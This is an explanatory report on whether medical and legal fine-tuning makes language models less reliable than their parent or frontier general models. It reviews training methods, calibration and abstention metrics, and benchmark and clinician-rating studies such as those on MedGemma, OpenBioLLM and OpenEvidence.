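# Why domain-specialized fine-tuning can make language models less reliable than generalist models

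## What is a specialist model, and what does it mean for one to be less reliable?

Domain-specialized fine-tuning is the further training of a general-purpose language model on material from one field, such as medicine, law, finance or programming. The hope is that more training on medical text, for example, will lead to fewer medical mistakes. Many comparisons find no gain, some find that the extra training made a model less accurate or more overconfident, and others find clear improvements. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of whether fine-tuning harmed a given model with the question of whether a specialized model is worse than the best general model that a hospital or law firm could use instead.

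A generalist model is a language model trained for broad use and not adapted to one field. A specialist model is a generalist trained further on one field's data, and the generalist it started from is its parent. Frontier models are the strongest generalists available at a given time.

### How developers make a generalist

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next in the text.

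The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such model, so we can compare their sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 32 billion weights went through general pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, then a much smaller stage on selected code, mathematics and question-answering data, then a stage on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about nine days.

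*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a model that has only been pretrained treats an instruction as text to complete, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning fixes this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers first train the model on example prompts with good answers. People then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict those rankings. Developers use its scores to adjust the language model towards better-ranked answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger models that had only been pretrained.

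### Ways of specializing it

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of training, predicting the next token, on raw text from one field, such as journal articles, clinical guidelines or court decisions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical systems, describes one example, EHR-R1, whose developers used 3.5 million patient records. A model can learn a field's vocabulary and facts this way, but it gets little direct practice at answering questions.

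Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides that practice by training the model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Experts can write or check the answers, as they did for Google's Med-PaLM, but their time is expensive. Ren and colleagues find that developers more often take the answers from a stronger generalist such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, so much of what a medical specialist learns comes from a general model.

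In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward can simply mark multiple-choice answers right or wrong, as in AlphaMed's training, or it can combine accuracy with safety and coherence. Many medical models go through SFT first and RL afterwards.

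All three methods can change every weight in the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training and found that RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Part of this difference comes from how computers store the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that the common 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, and that RL makes very small updates because larger ones destabilize it.

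A small change inside the network can produce a large change in behaviour. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found that medical models closely resembled the models they were fine-tuned from, in their weights and in which internal units became active on medical text. Yet when they removed the shift that fine-tuning had produced in a medical version of Llama 3, its average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72% to 25%. The same operation on a medical version of Qwen2.5 lowered accuracy by only six points.

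LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to carry out any of this training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 4, $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model is initially identical to its parent, and subtracting $BA$ later restores the parent. While $BA$ is added, the model can still get worse even though $W_0$ is fixed, because it uses $W_0 + BA$ to compute every answer.

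### Products that leave the weights alone

A developer can also adapt a model to a field without training it. One way is prompting, which means writing better instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples. Another is retrieval, in which the system searches for relevant documents and gives the model passages from them along with the question. If a hospital changes its dosing guideline, it can replace the document the same afternoon. Because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, it also carries no risk of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training. However, the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread a relevant one.

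Many products sold as "medical AI" or "legal AI" rest largely on these techniques. Harvey (2025), whose software serves lawyers, announced that it would add generalist models from Anthropic and Google to its platform, and Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, describes running models from those two companies and OpenAI side by side as a deliberate choice. Some systems also involve fine-tuning. *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*, from dig.watch, reports that the company also planned to fine-tune some of its suppliers' models, and the survey by Ren and colleagues lists Med-PaLM 2 under SFT, prompting and retrieval. So a legal product's score, good or bad, is weak evidence about fine-tuning unless the vendor discloses which models and techniques the product uses. Vendors can make strong claims about reliability while disclosing much less about how their products work. *Hallucination-Free?*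 (2024) reports that LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in 2023 with a promise of "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

### Why people expected specialization to help

Early results were promising. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was a small model by present standards that filled in missing words rather than writing text. It had learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, where gene and drug names are rare. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued BERT's pretraining on biomedical abstracts and articles from collections totaling 18 billion words.

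Going by the reported averages, BioBERT beat BERT by about 2.6 points in recognizing biomedical names and 5.2 in question answering. The paper's headline gains, 0.62 and 12.24 points, are over the best earlier systems. The improvements in law were smaller. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) trained on 12 gigabytes of statutes, cases and contracts and mostly gained between 0.2 and 2.5 points over a carefully tuned BERT, with the largest gain on one of the harder tasks.

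It is unclear how far this carries over to modern models. A modern parent model has already been trained on a lot of specialist text; the pretraining data for Olmo 3, for instance, include a large collection of academic papers. The BERT-era tasks were also narrow, mostly labelling text or picking an answer out of a passage. In one of BioBERT's sources, about 30% of the questions had no exact answer in the passage supplied, and Lee and colleagues left such questions out of the training data. That was sensible for their purpose, but the results therefore reveal little about how a specialist behaves when the answer is missing.

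### What reliability consists of

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do not treat good average performance as proof of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. They score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately from accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. For a model that answers medical or legal questions, reliability should still include accuracy, along with four other measurable properties.

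Accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right. Factuality applies to free text, where there may be no single correct answer. It is the extent to which the statements in a summary or an explanation are true, or are supported by the source document. A fluent statement that fails this test is a hallucination. A model can pick the right option in an exam question and then justify it by citing a trial that never took place.

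Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. Describing a model's abstention requires measuring both how often it declines when it should and how often it declines when it could have answered correctly. Either measure alone is easy to game. For example, a model that refuses everything never hallucinates, but it also declines questions it could have answered correctly.

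Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. For language models, the confidence may be the probability that the network computes for an answer, or a percentage that it states when asked. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band $B_m$, and weight each gap by the band's share of the answers:

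$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are correct, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

On average, confidence and accuracy are 11 percentage points apart. Scientific papers still usually report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), but it ignores the sign of each gap, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it also depends on the number of bands. If 33 of the 40 less confident answers in the example were correct, the ECE would be 0.18 with two bands but zero with one, because average confidence and overall accuracy would both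 be 78%.

A model can also have a low ECE and still give useless confidence scores. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

Finally, stability concerns how a model performs when the wording or the task changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists paraphrases, formatting changes and mild shifts in conditions among the things to test. For paraphrases, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

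One of these properties can improve during training while another gets worse. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's error rate fell from 29% to 27% during part of its training, while its probabilities became less trustworthy. A claim that a model is "less reliable" should therefore specify the measure and what the model is being compared with.

### Two comparisons that answer different questions

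A matched comparison tests a specialist against the model it was adapted from. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) did this for ten medical language models and two medical models that also handle images, so size and architecture were identical within each pair. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits one can handicap another, and used resampling to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

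A frontier comparison tests a specialist against the strongest current generalists. Buyers need this comparison, but it mixes the effect of fine-tuning with differences in size, age and tools. Jeong and colleagues mention that the general Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outperformed MediTron-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size, on a public medical leaderboard. But MediTron was built on the older Llama 2, so the ranking doesn't show whether medical training helped or hurt it.

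Comparing a specialist with its parent can give a different result from comparing it with a frontier model, as two invented examples show. If the parent scores 60% on a medical exam, the specialist 66% and the frontier model 90%, fine-tuning helped, but the specialist is still far behind the frontier model. The reverse can happen on questions that have no answer. If the parent declines 70% of them, the specialist 50% and the frontier model 40%, fine-tuning made the model worse at declining, but the specialist still declines more often than the frontier model.

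Even a matched comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialist text, because the specialist has also had more training overall than its parent. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by giving a second copy of BERT the same amount of extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text. They then trained and tested each version on legal tasks. Results for two of these tasks appear below as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and misses.

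| Model | Finding the holding of a cited case | Spotting unfair contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.613 | 0.722 |
| BERT with extra general training | 0.623 | 0.773 |
| BERT with extra legal training | 0.680 | 0.750 |

On case holdings, most of the gain came from the legal text. On contract terms, the legal version beat its parent, but extra Wikipedia training did at least as well. Comparing the legal version only with its parent would have made legal specialization look responsible for the gain.

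## Do medical models beat the general models they were built from?

Most medical models released in 2023 and 2024 did not beat the general models they were built from. In matched comparisons they usually tied or lost, and some of the gains developers published probably came from testing the two models unevenly. Several models from 2025 and 2026 do beat their general versions on medical questions, but the gains depend heavily on how the model was trained and the type of question. Some of these newer models also became much worse at following instructions.

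### Ten medical models and their parents

Jeong and colleagues ran the most careful test of the earlier generation. They tested ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, built from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Most of the developers had trained their models on research articles from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) had already reported nearly the same result for seven of these models on knowledge questions. The longer, ten-model study added questions about real clinical notes, which are full of jargon, abbreviations and grammatical slips and read quite differently from journal articles.

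The researchers chose a prompt for each model on each dataset. They combined eleven layouts, one default and ten sampled at random, with ten sets of worked examples, and used whichever of the 110 combinations scored best for that model on a separate set of validation questions. Where a developer had recommended a layout, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples.

To check whether a difference in accuracy between the two models could be due to chance, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the test questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of those differences were all above zero, a loss if they were all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

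The table shows the percentage of comparisons (one pair of models on one dataset) that the medical model won, tied or lost. "Zero-shot" means that the model saw only the question, and "three-shot" means that it saw three worked examples first. In the "letter only" rows, the researchers restricted the model's output to an answer letter.

| Questions and setting | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
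| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three-shot | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge, three-shot, letter only | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three-shot | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes, three-shot, letter only | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |

On three-shot knowledge questions, the medical models won 11 of 89 comparisons and lost 34. More than half of those losses disappear when the models can output only a letter. This suggests many of the medical models could still pick the right option but often failed to give it in a form the scoring program accepted. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for example, often refused to answer questions about clinical notes or produced irrelevant text. Such failures make a model less reliable, but they are a different problem from losing medical knowledge.

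The worst figure in the table, a 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes, comes from only 30 comparisons. Full-length notes took up most of the text these models could process at once and left no room for worked examples, so the researchers could use only three datasets for prompts with examples. Two of those test whether a model can interpret clinical abbreviations. The zero-shot result covers up to eight datasets per model and is less lopsided.

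The two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, performed almost the same as the general models they were built from. They tied in 75% of zero-shot comparisons and 81% of three-shot ones, and won only 6.3% in each setting. Some of these ties reflect small tests, though, since five of the eight image datasets had 25 test questions each.

A medical model could still be a better starting point for further training, even if it is no better as released. To test this, Jeong and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune both models in each pair on the training questions for each task. The medical models then won 53.8% of comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none, but the average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties, so a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own notes would gain almost nothing by starting from one of these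 medical models.

A few medical models did beat their parents. BioMistral-7B won on 46.2% of the three-shot knowledge datasets and lost on none, although both it and its parent scored fairly low. On zero-shot clinical notes, Clinical-Camel-70B won 87.5% of its comparisons and the first version of Med42-70B won 75%, again with no losses. Both were built from a version of Llama 2 that had no instruction tuning, so the parent may have failed because it didn't respond to the question properly. Worked examples largely fix that problem. With three examples, Clinical-Camel won on none of the note datasets and lost on two of three, while Med42 still won on two of three, so Med42's advantage is harder to explain by the parent's lack of instruction tuning.

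### How uneven prompts can produce a win

The medical models were rarely better, and weak evaluations may explain why their developers still reported improvements. Jeong and colleagues reviewed how nine medical models had originally been evaluated. For three of them, the developers had not compared the model with the general model it was built from. None of the developers had tested for statistical significance, and only two of the nine evaluations even partly accounted for the effect of prompts.

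The researchers then compared the same models again, this time deliberately following these habits. They picked the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to its parent, and counted whichever model had the higher raw accuracy as the winner. On zero-shot knowledge questions, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% (8 of 89 comparisons) to 74.2% (66 of 89). On clinical notes it rose from 28% to 60%, and on image questions from 6.3% to 62.5%.

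Either habit can change the conclusion on its own. When Jeong and colleagues kept the significance test but tuned the prompt only for Clinical-Camel-70B, its three-shot win rate on knowledge questions rose from 0% to 54.5%, and its loss rate fell from 36.4% to 0%. When they tuned the prompts for both models but skipped the significance test, the win rate of LLaVA-Med-7B, a vision-language model, rose from 12.5% to 62.5%.

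The best prompts for a medical model and its parent can look almost identical. On one set of clinical questions, the best layout for Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, while the best layout for its parent put hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The two prompts otherwise differed only in their worked examples.

This result means that a developer who spends weeks finding prompts that suit a new medical model, then runs the parent model once with the same prompts, can expect to see an improvement even if the training achieved nothing. The result doesn't show that every published gain was false.

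### Journal cases and missing information

Many of the knowledge questions in that study came from exam collections that had been online for years. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) chose material that the developers of medical models were less likely to have used for fine-tuning. They used 347 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), along with practical tasks such as summarizing a patient's problems and assigning diagnosis codes to a hospital discharge summary.

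They also used LongHealth, a set of questions about 20 long, fictional patient records. In the first task, the record contains the answers. The second task adds unrelated documents to the input. The third directly tests abstention, because the information is missing and the model has to recognize this.

The results for OpenBioLLM, a medical model built on Llama 3, depend strongly on size. All figures are percentages.

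| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 64.3 | 30.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| JAMA cases | 57.1 | 17.9 | 65.0 | 66.4 |
| LongHealth, answer in the record | 68.3 | 37.55 | 81.65 | 80.2 |
| LongHealth, unrelated documents added | 66.55 | 41.75 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| LongHealth, information missing | 56.25 | 1.55 | 91.7 | 62.9 |
| Diagnosis codes that are valid | 61.93 | 51.16 | 93.94 | 73.65 |

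The 70-billion-parameter pair is more informative. OpenBioLLM-70B matched the general model it was built from on the multiple-choice journal cases, so testing only those cases would have suggested that medical fine-tuning was harmless. It also came within about two points of the general model when the patient record contained the answer. But when the information was missing, it was correct only 62.9% of the time, against 91.7% for the general model. About a quarter of the diagnosis codes it produced were invalid, compared with 6% for the general model.

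The gaps are very large at 8 billion parameters, but they probably overstate the harm from medical training. Dorfner and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been through Meta's own instruction tuning, whereas Jeong and colleagues list plain Llama-3-8B as OpenBioLLM-8B's parent. Some of the 34-point gap on NEJM cases may therefore come from the quality of Meta's tuning. But OpenBioLLM-8B also did badly against plain Llama-3-8B, winning none of the 13 zero-shot knowledge tests and losing seven.

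The same problem may explain why the two studies disagree about BioMistral-7B. It scored lower than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on NEJM cases (37.2% to 46.4%) and on missing information (7.8% to 42.45%). But its developers built it from version 0.1, which it often beat in the tests by Jeong and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the medical training may have improved version 0.1 by less than Mistral's own developer did in making version 0.2.

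Dorfner and colleagues also found that specialist models did better in some cases. Med42-70B scored 56.5% on NEJM cases, against 43.5% for the chat version of Llama 2. JSL-MedMNX-7B, another model built on Mistral, recognized missing information more often than the general Mistral model (52.25% against 42.45%), but it was much worse at questions whose answers were in the record. So medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model worse at abstaining.

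The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the researchers didn't search for the best prompt for each model, so some gaps may be prompt effects of the kind described above. The journal cases had also been available online, so some may have been in the general models' pretraining data. That shouldn't favour the general models much, because each medical model starts with everything its parent learned and would be at a disadvantage only on cases it later forgot.

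The two studies cover models that developers built in 2023 and 2024 by training Llama and Mistral models on mostly public medical text. These models are now old, and newer base models and training methods could give a different result.

### MedGemma and Gemma 3

Google's MedGemma is a useful test because Google also made and released its parent, Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers had a larger model answer questions from the training portions of several medical exam collections, plus 200,000 synthetic questions. They then trained MedGemma to imitate those answers, a method known as distillation. They also trained a version with 4 billion weights on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. To limit forgetting, they mixed in the original general data during image training.

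On MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 64.4%, against 50.7% for Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% against 74.9%, but this comparison is less direct because MedGemma used extra computation when answering. Both MedGemma versions had trained on other questions from the same collection. MedXpertQA, a set of difficult specialist questions that the developers kept out of training, is a stricter test. On it, the smaller MedGemma scored 14.2% against Gemma 3's 11.6%, and the larger one scored 25.7% against 15.7%.

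The gains on images were larger. Accuracy in classifying tissue samples rose from 37.1% to 69.8%, and in grading diabetic eye disease from 14.4% to 64.9%. On two chest X-ray collections that the developers had not used in training, scores rose by 15.5 and 18.1 points. One plausible reason is that Gemma 3 had been trained on plenty of medical text but relatively few labelled tissue slides or retinal photographs, so it had more left to learn about images. However, the small model's score on college biology fell from 77.8% to 70.8%, and the developers report minor decreases on general tests.

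These are a developer's own figures, but outside groups have also found gains. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers and scored each model by how often it beat the others. MedGemma scored 0.378 to Gemma 3's 0.321 at the smaller size and 0.502 to 0.461 at the larger, with gains on most of the benchmarks. Ren and colleagues measured a relative gain of about 17% for the small MedGemma over its parent. So the older finding that medical training adds almost nothing doesn't hold for MedGemma and Gemma 3.

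Further medical training hasn't clearly improved performance. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports a 5% improvement on MedQA over the first MedGemma, but small losses on two older image tests. In the broader suite run by Warner and colleagues, the small version of MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.376, and the small version of the first MedGemma scored 0.378.

MedGemma's advantage also seems to depend on whether the model has to answer from memory. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. Language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's when neither model had source material. When retrieval supplied the material, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. If this holds more widely, a hospital that already gives its model the relevant guideline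 has less to gain from medical fine-tuning.

### One training recipe, six parents

MedGemma comes from one training recipe applied to one model family, so its success could be due to either. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving six general models the same medical training. The training used about 534,000 examples based on public medical questions, clinical guidelines and patient cases, with answers written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

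Apertus-70B improved by 5.28 points on the average of four exam-style tests, OLMo-2-32B by 4.92 and Apertus-8B by 3.32. The other three models, two EuroLLM models and Gemma-3-27B, changed by less than a point, which is within the margin of error. MedGemma-27B, which starts from a model of the same family and size as Gemma-3-27B, averaged 63.75% on five medical tests, while the MeditronFO version of Gemma-3-27B averaged 58.65%. The training recipe clearly matters, and starting from a good general model doesn't guarantee that a given medical dataset will help.

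All six fine-tuned models improved on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which a grading model checks each answer against criteria written by physicians. But they also wrote longer answers, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Correcting for length shrank Apertus-70B's gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. Four models still had significant gains, but the fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-27B and EuroLLM-22B scored significantly worse than the originals.

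Four of the six models also lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, a non-medical test of whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a different teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, to write the training answers for Apertus-70B, instruction following was 6.8 points better, but the exam average was 1.86 points lower. They say they have no evidence about the models' calibration or their safety in deployment.

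### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Recent medical models trained with reinforcement learning tend to improve most in open-ended conversation, and some get worse at exam questions. The 235-billion-weight Baichuan-M3 scores about the same as its Qwen3 parent on the checkable benchmarks run by Warner and colleagues (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, cites a project called ConRub-Med, in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-32B's score on HealthBench Hard, the most difficult part of that test, from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its accuracy on MedXpertQA from 22.41% to 17.55%.

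NAVER's team found the same trade-off with Gemma-4-31B. Fine-tuning on simulated consultations improved its HealthBench scores but lowered its MedXpertQA score by 5.61 points, even though the training data included exam questions. A single round of reinforcement learning on all the medical tasks together recovered only part of that loss.

To address this, the team trained up to four specialists, each with a reward suited to its task. For exam questions and diagnoses, the reward was for matching the known answer. For consultations, a judge model scored each response against a list of criteria. The team then trained one final model, starting again from Gemma, on its own answers. The specialist for each type of question gave feedback on every token, based on how the specialist's probabilities differed from those of the original pretrained model.

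When allowed to reason before answering, the resulting KMed-31B scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, against 23.80 for its parent. On four multiple-choice medical tests, it stayed within 0.3 points of its parent. The same recipe improved Qwen3.8-27B on all six medical tests and all six general ones. A separate Gemma version trained to answer without reasoning lost one to three points on instruction following and tool use, far less than the MeditronFO models lost.

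Answer length is a concern here too, because the headline HealthBench scores are not corrected for it. The team showed the problem while choosing a reward for the consultation specialist. Rewarding each criterion separately produced a score of 56.19 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.50 when the judge gave one overall rating. But it also made the answers about twice as long, and after correction for length its score was 3.82, compared with 31.94 for the overall rating. The team chose the overall rating, and they acknowledge that correcting for length still changes the ranking of models on this test.

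Even so, KMed suggests that medical fine-tuning can improve how a model handles missing information when the training data teach this directly, although OpenBioLLM-70B became worse than its parent at recognizing missing information on LongHealth. The simulated patients in KMed's training often held back relevant details at first, and the model answers used for training came with instructions to identify missing information, ask about it and avoid inventing facts about the patient. In the version that answers without reasoning, the score rose from 22.90 to 47.32 on conversations that call for seeking more context, and from 25.09 to 50.07 on those that call for expressing uncertainty.

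## Do frontier general models answer medical questions more reliably than medical specialists?

Frontier general models hallucinate far less than the medical models tested alongside them. The evidence on commercial products for doctors is mixed. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, clinicians rated answers from three frontier models above those from two clinical products. In a preprint from the same month, one of those products beat three frontier models. Neither study can show what fine-tuning contributed, because the companies haven't disclosed how they built the products.

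### Hallucination rates in general and medical models

Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. They counted an output as a hallucination if it was factually wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. This definition includes ordinary reasoning mistakes as well as invented facts.

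The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) also cites these figures. The reported Mann–Whitney U statistic of 27 implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

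Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. If that is generally true, training a model on more medical text would address only a minority of its errors. But the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one set of test questions.

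*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* suggests that the gap arises because narrow clinical training gives a model strong expectations about what it will see, while broad training leaves it better calibrated. The comparison can't confirm this, because the medical and general models also differ in size and age. MedGemma appears more reliable than Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, physicians found inaccuracies in 15.4% of the small MedGemma's answers to open-ended medical questions and in 18.5% of Gemma 3's.

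*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) comes closer to holding size constant. It compares three medical models with 7 billion weights to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model with 8 billion, on about 21,000 medical questions. The hallucination rates were 44.6% for BioMistral, 55.7% for Meditron, 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA and 20.8% for Llama. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the medical models' rates ranged from 57% to 75%, and Llama's was 29%.

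Model size can't explain a gap that large, but model age might, because all three medical models were built on models older than Llama 3.1. A hospital choosing among these four should still pick Llama 3.1.

### Detecting another model's hallucinations

A hospital could also use a language model to check answers written by people or other models. *MedHallu* (2025) tests this with 10,000 medical question-answer pairs containing hallucinated answers. It includes false answers at several levels of difficulty and uses votes by several models to reduce the influence of any one. Existing models struggled most with false answers close in meaning to the correct one.

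General models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones when given relevant knowledge with the question, which fits the MedMeta result for MedGemma. Letting models answer "not sure" also improved precision, the share of answers flagged as hallucinations that were in fact hallucinations, but a person then has to check the cases the model leaves undecided.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

Most doctors are more likely to use a product such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI than to run BioMistral or MedGemma themselves. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) first compared these two products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The journal version replaced the three general models with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and added a test with human raters. The accompanying *Peer Review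 File* contains the reviewers' criticisms and detailed results.

The researchers sampled 500 medical licensing-exam questions from MedQA and 500 questions from HealthBench. The three frontier models graded every HealthBench answer by majority vote. The frontier models outscored both clinical products on both tests. Part of that lead may be due to timing, because the researchers collected the products' answers between September and November 2025 but queried the frontier models in February 2026.

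The human ratings are better evidence. The researchers took 100 anonymized queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. All systems answered these queries in February 2026, including Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, which the researchers used as a baseline. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and three of them rated each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could flag it as harmful or hallucinated.

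The table gives each system's average score, followed by the number of times raters mentioned certain problems in their written comments on low-scoring answers.

| System | Average score (1–4) | Factual error | Incomplete | Safety-critical omission | Disorganized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
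| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Every significant difference was between one of the three frontier models and one of the other three systems, so the clinical products did not do significantly better than a free search feature. Raters' comments suggest that factual errors explain little of the gap between the frontier models and the clinical products. They noted about as many factual errors in OpenEvidence's answers as in those of GPT-5.2 or Claude, but more often found OpenEvidence's answers incomplete or hard to follow. Its average clarity score was only 2.84. The comment counts are rough because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

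The clinicians agreed much more about the systems than about individual answers. All 12 ranked the frontier models above the clinical products. For individual answers, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Ratings were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale. The overall ranking can still be sound because averaging 300 ratings per system largely cancels out random disagreements, though it would not remove a bias the raters share, such as a liking for fluent prose.

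The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content (P = 0.55) or hallucinations (P = 0.42). The study therefore offers no evidence that the frontier models hallucinated less, which is what many readers would take "more reliable" to mean. It also doesn't establish that the systems are equally safe. Raters agreed about 97% of the time on whether to flag a hallucination, probably because they almost never flagged one, and 100 queries are too few to compare the rates of rare events.

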